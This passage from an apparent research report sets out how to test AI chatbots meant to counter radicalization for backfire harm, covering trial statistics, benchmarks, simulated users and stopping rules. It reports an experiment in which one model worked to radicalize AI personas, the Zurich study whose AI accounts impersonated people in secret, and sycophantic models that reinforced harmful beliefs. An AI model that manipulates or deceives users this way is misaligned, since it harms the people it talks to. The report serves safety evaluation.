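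In their Kirk study, support for political violence was almost the same after the debunking dialogue as after an unrelated chat, but this result is only partly reassuring. With 530 people in one group and 257 in the other, the formula gives a 90 percent interval that would extend about 0.13 standard deviations either side of the estimate. That is narrow enough to rule out an average harm of 0.2 standard deviations, but not one of 0.1. The participants were also conspiracy believers in general, few of whom are likely to be at risk of violence.

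### Recruiting people at risk

Screening makes such a trial much cheaper. Researchers would still have to screen about 49,500 people, but only the 2,480 at risk would go on to the full trial. At invented prices of $0.20 for a screening questionnaire and $5 for a full session, the trial would cost about $22,300 instead of $247,500. Researchers could also recruit where people at risk are more common, such as on certain forums. If 40 percent of recruits were at risk, about 6,200 recruits would be enough without screening.

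Both methods make the trial less realistic. People who tell a stranger that they support an armed group and then join a study are probably less suspicious than those who refuse. Questions about extremism may also put participants on guard or make them feel accused before the conversation starts. Researchers can reduce the second problem by asking the questions weeks earlier, in a long survey on many subjects, but they still can't conclude that the message is safe for people who would never volunteer.

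### What to compare the message with

The choice of control group determines which harms a trial can detect.

| Control group receives | What the comparison reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole effect of the conversation, including annoyance at having it | Which part of the conversation caused the effect |
| An unrelated chat with the same AI | The effect of the attempt to persuade | Harm from talking to an AI at all |
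| A static list of facts | Whether conversation does better or worse than a leaflet | Harm that the facts also cause |
| A session with a human counsellor | Whether the AI is an acceptable substitute | Whether either is better than nothing |

Backfire is harm compared with no message at all, so the most direct test is a comparison with a group that receives nothing. In the Kirk study, support for political violence averaged about 12 out of 100 after both the dialogue and the chat, but 9.9 after the list of facts. Although none of these differences was significant, the dialogue looks neutral compared with the chat and slightly harmful compared with the list. If the gap is real, either the facts lowered support or both conversations raised it. The study could not show which, because it had no group that received nothing.

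An unrelated chat used as a comparison also has to avoid the study's topic entirely. Ohio State University's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence* describes an AI interviewer that clarified survey questions about political violence. People's answers became more polarized after the clarification, which suggests that the interview itself influenced their opinions.

Axelsson warns that comparing a chatbot with an established treatment is informative only if good evidence supports that treatment, and the evidence for mentoring is weak. A company might still prefer to compare its chatbot with a counsellor, because "as safe as a youth worker" sounds impressive. The chatbot would pass even if it hardened people's views, as long as the counsellor hardened them equally. Standards could also slip if each new chatbot is allowed to be 0.1 standard deviations worse than the last, since the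 third replacement could then be 0.3 worse than the original.

Adding a group that receives nothing would solve both problems, and the European Medicines Agency considers such three-group trials scientifically ideal. But withholding help from someone who may become violent is hard to justify, so this design best suits people whom no programme would otherwise reach.

### What to measure, and when

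A trial that measures only belief could miss most of the harms a message might do.

| Outcome | How to measure it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Confidence from 0 to 100 in several specific claims, including one in the person's own words | Before, straight after, and one to two months later |
| Support for violence | Approval of specific acts and, separately, willingness to take part | Before, straight after, and one to two months later |
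| Momentary reactance | Ratings of anger and of threat to one's freedom, plus a written list of thoughts | Straight after |
| Trust in the source | Ratings of the operator's honesty and expertise, and of related services such as helplines | Before, straight after, and one to two months later |
| Seeking extremist content | Choices between links, or browsing records that people agree to share | Straight after and over the following weeks |
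| Willingness to seek help | Clicks on a helpline link, and actual contact with the service | Straight after and over the following months |

Questions about violence should be specific. The survey behind *Life events and change in support for political violence* asks whether violence is justified for named purposes, such as stopping people with different beliefs from voting. It also asks which acts, from property damage to homicide, respondents would be willing to commit, and against whom. *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society* found that most people who endorsed political violence were unwilling to take part in it, so a trial needs to measure approval and willingness separately.

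Indirect outcomes, such as a sense of belonging, are a poor substitute for direct measures of radical attitudes. Wolfowicz and colleagues report that most known risk factors have correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 with radicalization. Suppose a chatbot increases people's sense of belonging by 0.3 standard deviations, and belonging has a correlation of −0.2 with radical attitudes. Even if the link were entirely causal, radical attitudes would fall by only 0.06 standard deviations.

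To test whether people seek out propaganda, researchers can offer a link that appears to lead to an extremist channel but opens a harmless page. This records the choice without exposing anyone to extremist material, though researchers should explain the deception afterwards. Braddock worked with his university's ethics board on ways to make it hard for participants in propaganda experiments to pursue the groups they had read about.

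The delayed measurements matter because harm can take time to appear. A man who leaves a conversation annoyed may spend the next week looking for rebuttals to the AI's arguments. Researchers should apply the harm margin to participants' views a month later as well as to those reported straight after the conversation.

### People who quit the conversation

People who quit a conversation in anger may be the ones it harmed, so leaving them out of the analysis can hide a backfire. Suppose 1,000 people start talking to a chatbot and 60 leave. Support for violence falls by 0.03 standard deviations among those who stay but rises by a full standard deviation among those who leave. If researchers count only the people who stayed, the chatbot seems to help slightly, even though it raised average support across all 1,000 people by about 0.03 standard deviations.

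In the Trump study, people quit the debunking dialogue far more often than the unrelated chat. In the Kirk study, they quit the two at similar rates. The debunking group, which was twice as large as each of the others, lost 28 people (about 2.8 percent), while the unrelated chat lost 12 (about 2.4 percent) and the list of facts lost three. Most people who quit the Kirk study may simply have disliked chatting with an AI.

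Costello and colleagues assumed that people who quit hadn't changed their views, which is cautious when testing for a benefit but not when testing for harm. They also calculated Lee bounds, which remove the highest or lowest scores from the group that lost fewer people until both groups have lost the same share. This method estimates the effect on people who would have stayed in either group, so it can't show what happened to anyone the debunking drove away.

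Researchers running a harm trial could instead calculate how much the views of people who quit would need to have hardened to change the conclusion. If 8 percent quit and the message had no effect on the rest, the average harm would reach 0.1 standard deviations only if the views of those who quit had hardened by an average of 1.25 standard deviations. Readers can then judge whether that is plausible.

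Getting answers from the people who quit is better still. Researchers can let participants leave the conversation at any time and still pay them in full for completing the final questionnaire. Some answers may still be missing. The European Medicines Agency warns that filling them in the same way for both groups makes the groups look more alike, which can hide harm. Axelsson adds that filling in each person's last recorded answer makes the confidence interval too narrow.

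The same problem affects follow-up surveys. Among people who returned a month after the Kirk study, those who had done the debunking dialogue scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs than the rest. After the researchers adjusted for who had returned, the difference fell to 2.3 points and was no longer significant.

### Careless and joking respondents

Careless answers can outnumber sincere ones when an opinion is rare. In a December 2023 poll by The Economist and YouGov, one in five young Americans said the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) explains that this was an opt-in poll, for which pollsters recruit people online and often pay them. When Pew Research Center put the same question to a panel recruited from random addresses, only 3 percent of adults under 30 agreed. In an earlier opt-in survey by Pew, 12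 percent of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

Support for violence is especially easy to overstate. In *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) criticized a common question with five possible answers, four of which count as support, so someone who answers at random has an 80 percent chance of appearing to support violence. In one of their studies, 31 percent of people failed a simple engagement test. If they all answered at random and nobody supported violence, a survey would still report 24.8 percent support (0.31 × 0.8). With better questions and only engaged respondents, their median estimate was 2.9 percent, compared with 18.5 percent in earlier surveys.

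Careless respondents can hide a message's real effect, because their answers don't depend on the message. This makes it harder to show that a message works, but in a harm trial it can make a harmful message look safe. That is a greater danger than a false difference between the groups, which random assignment usually prevents by spreading careless respondents across both. Suppose researchers had recruited everyone in the opt-in poll who called the Holocaust a myth. If the true figure was 3 percent, about 17 in 20 of those recruits would have been insincere. A message that hardened the sincere ones by half a standard deviation would raise the average by only 0.075 standard deviations, and a large enough trial would find the harm to be below 0.1.

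Careless answers can also mislead researchers about who is at risk. Westwood and colleagues found that disengaged respondents made the links between personal traits and support for violence look about four times as strong as they were.

Better questions help researchers measure support for political violence more accurately. Westwood and colleagues described a specific act, offered a neutral middle answer, and checked whether people remembered which state the act had happened in. Clear wording also matters. In the Ohio State research, interviews conducted by an AI showed that most people who seemed to support political violence had misunderstood the question, and some had taken "force" to mean legal pressure.

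Researchers should check that people are paying attention before assigning them to groups. If they check afterwards, they may exclude people whom the message made so angry that they stopped reading. Costello and colleagues screened people beforehand, partly with a hidden instruction that only automated respondents would follow, which caught three in the first study and ten in the second. Tyler, Grimmer and Westwood (2024) note in *A Statistical Framework to Engage the Problem of Disengaged Survey Respondents* that researchers still don't agree on how to use such checks, so researchers should report a trial's results with and without the people who failed.

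### Participants who guess the desired answer

Some participants give the answer they think the researchers want, which can hide a backfire if people who have become more hostile say the opposite. Costello and colleagues cite studies that found little sign of such answers in anonymous online experiments, and argue that participants are unlikely to remember what the researchers wanted a month or two later. That is reasonable for anonymous volunteers, but not for a prisoner who thinks his release depends on his answers.

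Questions asked before a message can reveal its purpose. Braddock suggests leaving them out when this is a concern, but then the trial needs more people. A compromise is the Solomon four-group design, in which only half of the message group and half of the control group answer the early questions, so researchers can see whether the questions changed the message's apparent effect. Researchers can also record what people do later, such as whether they contact a helpline, because actions are harder to fake out of politeness than survey answers.

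### Testing many subgroups and outcomes

If researchers run nine independent tests on a harmless message at the 5 percent level, they have a 37 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁹). The 2020 trial by Bélanger and colleagues tested nine messages for an interaction with need for closure, but the tests weren't independent because they shared a control group.

The simplest correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, so each result needs a p-value below about .006. This makes false alarms less likely but real harm easier to miss. If an uncorrected result suggests backfire, it is safer to run a new trial with that subgroup than to treat the result as proof of harm.

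Suppose that, to count as safe, a message has to pass a harm test on all six outcomes in the table above. Adding outcomes doesn't make it easier for a harmful message to pass, because it still has to pass the test for the outcome it worsens, but it does make a harmless message more likely to fail. If each test has 80 percent power and the outcomes are independent, a harmless message has only a 26 percent chance of passing all six. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes about 2,360 people per group instead of 1,240. Real outcomes tend to change together, so the required sample would be somewhat smaller.

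### Preregistration and pooling

Preregistration means publishing a trial's plan before collecting the data. For a harm trial, the plan should state the margin, who counts as at risk, the main outcomes, and how the researchers will handle careless respondents and people who quit. Costello and colleagues preregistered the main analyses of their Kirk study but not their Trump study.

Without a published plan, a company whose chatbot persuaded nobody could relabel the trial as proof of safety. The European Medicines Agency says it is rarely acceptable to switch from a test of benefit to a test of non-inferiority after a trial has begun, partly because researchers may choose the margin to suit the data. Axelsson reports that researchers often present inconclusive non-inferiority trials as if they supported the new treatment. A plan can prevent this by stating in advance that an inconclusive result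 won't count as a pass.

Few organizations could recruit 2,480 at-risk people alone, but several could combine their results. Four trials with 310 at-risk people per group could each rule out harm beyond 0.2 standard deviations, and together they could rule out harm beyond 0.1. The organizations would need to define risk in the same way and ask the same questions. They would also need to include every trial, because the pooled result would understate harm if companies withheld unfavorable results.

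Pooling also works best when trials test the same thing, but AI systems change often. Suppose the true effects of different versions average zero but vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. About one version in six would raise support for violence by more than 0.1, even though the pooled average showed no harm. A pooled analysis should therefore report how much results vary between versions, and a version that does badly needs its own trial.

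## Testing an AI system in stages before release

A trial large enough to rule out harm to people at risk would expose more than a thousand of them to a system that might harden their views. Developers should therefore run this trial last, after tests that can catch the worst faults without endangering anyone, and should treat passing each stage only as a sign that the system is ready for the next.

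| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Experts read transcripts | Insults, false claims, missed threats | Faults in conversations nobody has read |
| Benchmarks | Poor replies to a fixed set of situations | Faults in other situations |
| Simulated users | Rare bad replies, and yielding in long conversations | Anger and counter-arguing in real people |
| Low-risk volunteers | Annoyance, confusion, people quitting | Backfire among people who sympathize with violence |
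| People with relevant views, supported by practitioners | Common or severe bad reactions | Rare harm, and harm to people without support |
| Limited release with a randomized comparison | Average harm above the margin in normal use | Very rare or slow harm, and harm from later versions |

### Expert review

Reviewers should include people who work with members of extremist groups, because a reply that seems kind to an engineer may sound like an accusation to a former militant. Several reviewers should read each conversation, since even experts disagree. Dukić and colleagues report that two analysts scored each of the 1,800 replies in ISD's chatbot tests. After discussing their differences, the analysts still disagreed on some replies, though fewer than 100.

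Simple agreement rates can also overstate how consistent reviewers are. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two experts rated 94 items from conversations between users and mental-health chatbots. They agreed on 76 items about whether a reply had to refer the user to help. But they would have agreed on about 58 by chance, so their improvement over chance was only half of what was possible (18 out of 36).

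*DistressBench* (2026), a set of 718 simulated exchanges about suicide and self-harm, found that clinicians' safety ratings of single turns were unreliable. Reviewers of an AI persuader should therefore judge whole conversations as well as single replies.

### Benchmarks for extremism

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that lets developers compare systems. Most extremism benchmarks measure whether an AI will help an attacker. Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, built one for terrorist misuse, and three in five models failed it, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. In a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and found that eight of ten popular chatbots would help plan violence (Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*). An AI persuader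 must pass such tests, but they don't measure whether it can persuade anyone, since a chatbot that refused every request would also pass.

The Christchurch Call Foundation and Digital Public Square, a Canadian non-profit, are building a benchmark for an earlier point, when someone's motivation to cause harm is still developing. Windeler and Rice describe three steps in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*. The team writes opening messages that a vulnerable user might send, drawing on public evidence about real extremists. A simulated user then talks with the chatbot, and judges score the whole conversation against set criteria. The experts who check the scenarios include practitioners who work with people leaving violent extremism. The team is comparing AI judges with human ones but treats the experts' verdicts as the standard.

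Rice told Jankowicz that in some scenarios, the user is looking for information, and the chatbot has to recognize when to refuse or give only part of an answer. In the rest, the user expresses a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid making them more extreme. Workshops with governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups settled on three criteria, the most basic being that a chatbot must avoid ideological escalation.

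By 18 November 2026, the benchmark was called Elevate and the team had tested 11 chatbots. Rice expects to refine it. The majority of judges decides, so a conversation that two out of five considered dangerous would pass. Developers should therefore read the split decisions as well as the failures.

The benchmark may also need to cover more kinds of violence. VOX-Pol's *Upcoming Webinar* (2026) announced a joint report by the Foundation and the VOX-Pol Institute that calls for separate evaluations of different threats, including nihilistic violence. An attacker who wants destruction for its own sake may never express an ideology that a chatbot could escalate.

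A system could score well on Elevate and still backfire. A chatbot that lectured every user about tolerance would never escalate anyone's ideology, but it might make many users angry.

Developers can also spoil a benchmark by training on it. Tech and Social Cohesion reports that customizing models with expert advice raised their scores by 65 percent on a different test, which covers advice about conflicts. Such tuning is useful, but developers need new scenarios afterward to find out whether the model improved or only learned the test.

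Testers should also test the finished product, because its safeguards may differ from those of the underlying model. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) found that Meta AI's consumer product blocked harmful requests before they reached the model, while Gemini's consumer version added almost no protection.

### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model playing a person. It can play someone hostile, lonely or persistent in thousands of conversations without anyone getting hurt. If an AI persuader gives a dangerous reply in one conversation in 1,000, then 3,000 simulated conversations have about a 95 percent chance of producing at least one such reply, provided the simulated users raise the same subjects as real ones.

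Mental-health researchers already work this way. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) combined five kinds of vulnerability with six intentions and nine chatbots, and ran each combination three times, for 810 conversations. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes simulated users who make typing errors and pursue a hidden aim.

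Nobody can read that many conversations carefully, so researchers usually have another model judge them, and its verdicts need checking too. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), an automated judge flagged ten of 20 real messages as facilitating violence, but people agreed on only three. It missed none, and flagging too much is the better error for a safety filter, but three true cases are too few to show that it seldom misses one. In the mental-health audit, 27 doctors rated 375 exchanges to check the automated judge. Developers of an AI persuader could have youth workers and former extremists check theirs in the same way.

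*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows both what simulation can do and how odd its results can be. The researchers had a small open model from Meta play 3,309 personas, each copied from one respondent to a US survey. One persona was a 34-year-old Catholic secretary in a large north-eastern city, slightly conservative and wary of strangers. A second copy of the model tried to make each persona more extreme over 30 turns. In some conversations it targeted a belief the persona considered important, such as the value of time outdoors, and in others a trivial one, such as whether mountains are more inspiring than beaches. Control conversations covered the same beliefs neutrally.

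Every five turns, the researchers asked the persona how much money and time it would give to the belief, how it felt about opponents, whether it would join a protest that might turn violent, and whether it would go to war. All these measures rose relative to the control conversations, more for important beliefs than for trivial ones.

Developers could test whether an AI persuader holds its position by having it talk with the same kind of relentless partner as in the study and checking whether it starts to agree. Researchers can also question a simulated user repeatedly and then delete the questions from its memory, which they can't do with a person.

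But the personas don't behave much like people. They became readier for war after discussing mountains and beaches, which seems unlikely to happen with many Americans. Some personas confused supporters of their belief with opponents, and by the end 6 to 8 percent of answers about important beliefs mentioned that the speaker was an AI. Rewording the question about war also changed the results. Seckin and colleagues write that "AI agents are not models of humans" and that their study doesn't show how vulnerable people are.

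Simulations have done better at predicting average results. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 answer as the participants in 70 American survey experiments. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. That could help a developer choose the most promising of ten messages, but it is less useful for ruling out backfire, because a correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with the real effects, not whether they correctly separate helpful messages from harmful ones. If every prediction were 0.2 standard deviations too favourable, the correlation would be just as high, but some harmful messages would look helpful.

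Reactance is particularly hard to simulate. People feel it when a message threatens a freedom they care about, but a model playing a person has no freedom to lose and may have learned in training to be agreeable. Developers should investigate if the simulated user responds angrily, but a calm response could mean either that the message is harmless or that the model is bad at playing angry people. Researchers could check by running the same conversations with people at risk of radicalization and comparing the results, but no published study seems to have done so.

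### From volunteers to a limited release

The first human participants should be adults who show no sign of extremist sympathies and know what the system is for. A few dozen are enough to show whether its tone grates or its questions confuse people, but it takes a few hundred to test whether it provokes more anger than a plain leaflet. These tests can't show how someone who admires a militant group would react.

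In the next stage, youth workers or rehabilitation programmes could invite people they already know, starting with low-risk, early-stage cases, the only ones for which Blasiak would use chatbots. A practitioner would be available during each conversation and talk to the participant afterwards. Researchers should measure anger and support for violence before that talk, because a good youth worker might undo any harm the chatbot did and make it look safe. They should measure both again a month later, although by then the practitioner's help will have affected the answers.

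A limited release comes closer to normal use. Suppose a platform offers a conversation about extremism to adults in one country, and 20,000 accept after reading what the study involves. The platform randomly assigns half of them to the AI persuader and half to its ordinary chatbot, and shows everyone the same helplines. It then checks whether any extra harm in the persuader group stays within a limit set in advance. If the results are acceptable, the platform can expand the release in steps, but the study won't show how the persuader affects people who declined the offer.

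### When to stop

The rules for stopping a trial should exist before it starts, when nobody has a disappointing result to explain away. They could include the following:

- A reply that encourages violence or helps with an attack halts the trial until developers have fixed the fault and repeated the earlier stages.
- A serious incident, such as a participant threatening someone or contacting a recruiter, pauses recruitment while a board independent of the developer investigates.
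- A significantly greater rise in support for violence than in the control group ends the trial early.
- Good early results don't end it, because a small trial can't establish safety.

Repeated checks for harm raise the chance of a false alarm. With five checks at the usual 5 percent threshold, a harmless system has about a 14 percent chance of failing at least one. Researchers can use stricter thresholds for early checks, but a false alarm may be less serious here than a missed harm.

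Suppose 300 people at risk use the system and none comes to serious harm. If the true rate of harm were 1 percent, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Researchers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent, but not that it is zero. For n users without a case, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.)

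| Users with no serious harm | Highest plausible rate | Possible cases among a million similar users |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

If the true rate were one in 1,000, a trial with 300 users would have a 26 percent chance of at least one case. A developer who considered that rate unacceptable would need about 3,000 users without a case before expanding the release.

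The rule also assumes that researchers notice every case. If they notice only half, finding no cases among 300 users is compatible with a rate of 2 percent. If only 15 of the 300 users were at risk, the limit for people at risk would be about 18 percent. One case among the 300 would raise the overall limit to about 1.6 percent, but it wouldn't show that the AI caused the harm, since people also turn to violence without talking to a chatbot. The board would have to read the conversation and look for other causes.

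### Handing over, retesting and monitoring

The system needs a way to pass a user to a human, as ThroughLine's planned tool would. Clear triggers include a user asking for a person, naming a target, having access to a weapon, or talking of suicide. The AI should tell the user who will join the conversation and what that person can read. Practitioners in Blasiak's workshops wanted to know who would run and monitor such a system and how it would handle disclosures, so developers should settle these questions before recruiting anyone.

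A trial should test the handover to a person as well as the conversation. Suppose 100 users need to talk to a person. If 60 accept the offer and the service answers 80 percent of them, 48 get help. A developer that reported only how often the AI offered help would not show that the other 52 got none.

Developers also have to repeat tests after updates, including those unrelated to extremism. Dukić and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after concerns that its greater agreeableness was reinforcing harmful beliefs. An AI persuader built on that model could have started giving in to users even though its own instructions hadn't changed.

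Developers can't run a trial with thousands of at-risk people after every update. A workable rule would be to repeat the benchmarks and simulated conversations each time, and to run a new human trial if the results get worse or the underlying model changes. Developers should also keep the previous version available so they can restore it quickly.

After release, the company can keep giving a small random group of consenting users the ordinary chatbot to detect a gradual rise in harm. It should also track complaints, people who quit and failed handovers. Reviewers need to read some conversations to the end. In ISD's tests, the average risk score of the nine mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end, so reviewers who read only the opening replies would have missed part of the problem.

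### What went wrong on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people post opinions and invite others to challenge them. Their AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. In some, the AI pretended to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model used the user's earlier posts to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. The researchers falsely told this model that the users had given informed consent.

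The community's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to follow the platform's rules and inform participants as far as possible, but its advice wasn't binding. The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the experiment unrealistic, and they told the moderators only after it ended. The moderators told the community in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, the university issued a formal warning, and the researchers agreed not to publish their results.

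People on r/changemyview had asked for arguments, but they hadn't agreed to read invented life stories or take part in an experiment. Because the experiment was secret, participants couldn't withdraw, and nobody could check afterwards whether it had harmed them. Harm was also hard to detect because the researchers measured success by how often users said a comment had changed their minds. Anyone whose views hardened would have counted the same as someone who ignored the comment.

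A similar deception would be worse in counter-radicalization because, if discovered, it would confirm what recruiters say about the authorities. The Reddit study of private chats with people who posted abuse shows that researchers can ask for consent first. Most people decline, so asking makes a trial slower and less representative. But being open about the purpose may have little downside once people agree to talk, as the advance warning in Costello and colleagues' experiment suggests.

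### Control groups and confidentiality

The trial is meant to find out whether the chatbot works, so withholding it from a control group does not seem cruel. Both groups should still get ordinary help, including any mentor or treatment they already have and the same crisis support. Researchers can also promise the control group access to the chatbot later if it proves safe, but only after the main follow-up, because the comparison ends once the control group has it.

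Confidentiality is harder to promise. After the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Kaye reports, the Canadian government threatened to intervene over OpenAI's handling of the attacker's account. It would be indefensible for researchers to learn of a planned attack during a trial and not report it. But participants who fear being reported for their opinions will hide them, which will make the results worthless.

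The consent form should therefore say exactly what staff will report, such as a plan to hurt people at a particular place. It should also say who decides whether to report it, and that staff won't volunteer mere opinions to the police. This doesn't fully protect participants, because a court might demand the transcripts, and in some countries expressing support for a banned group can be a crime. Researchers should get legal advice first, store names separately from the conversations and delete what they don't need.

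### Who decides what is extreme

Measuring backfire requires deciding which changes in attitude count as worse. Few people would dispute that more support for bombing a market is worse. *Can AI Systems Radicalise Users?*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, found that every AI system it examined rejected jihadism but that the systems differed on Islamism, a broad term that also covers parties contesting elections. An AI persuader instructed to reduce "Islamism" could end up campaigning against a lawful party.

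A central problem, according to *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), is how to separate beneficial from harmful influence in a way that people can accept as legitimate. Neither an AI company nor an interior ministry is well placed to do this alone, because a company may want to avoid bad publicity and a ministry may find it convenient to call its opponents extremists.

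The narrowest defensible target for the AI's persuasion is support for violence against people. A board that includes members of the affected communities, civil liberties lawyers and practitioners could approve that definition and publish it along with the AI's instructions. The board could also check that the AI treats similar statements alike. If one simulated user wants independence for his region through a referendum and another wants it through car bombs, the AI should argue only against the second user's methods, whatever his region or religion.
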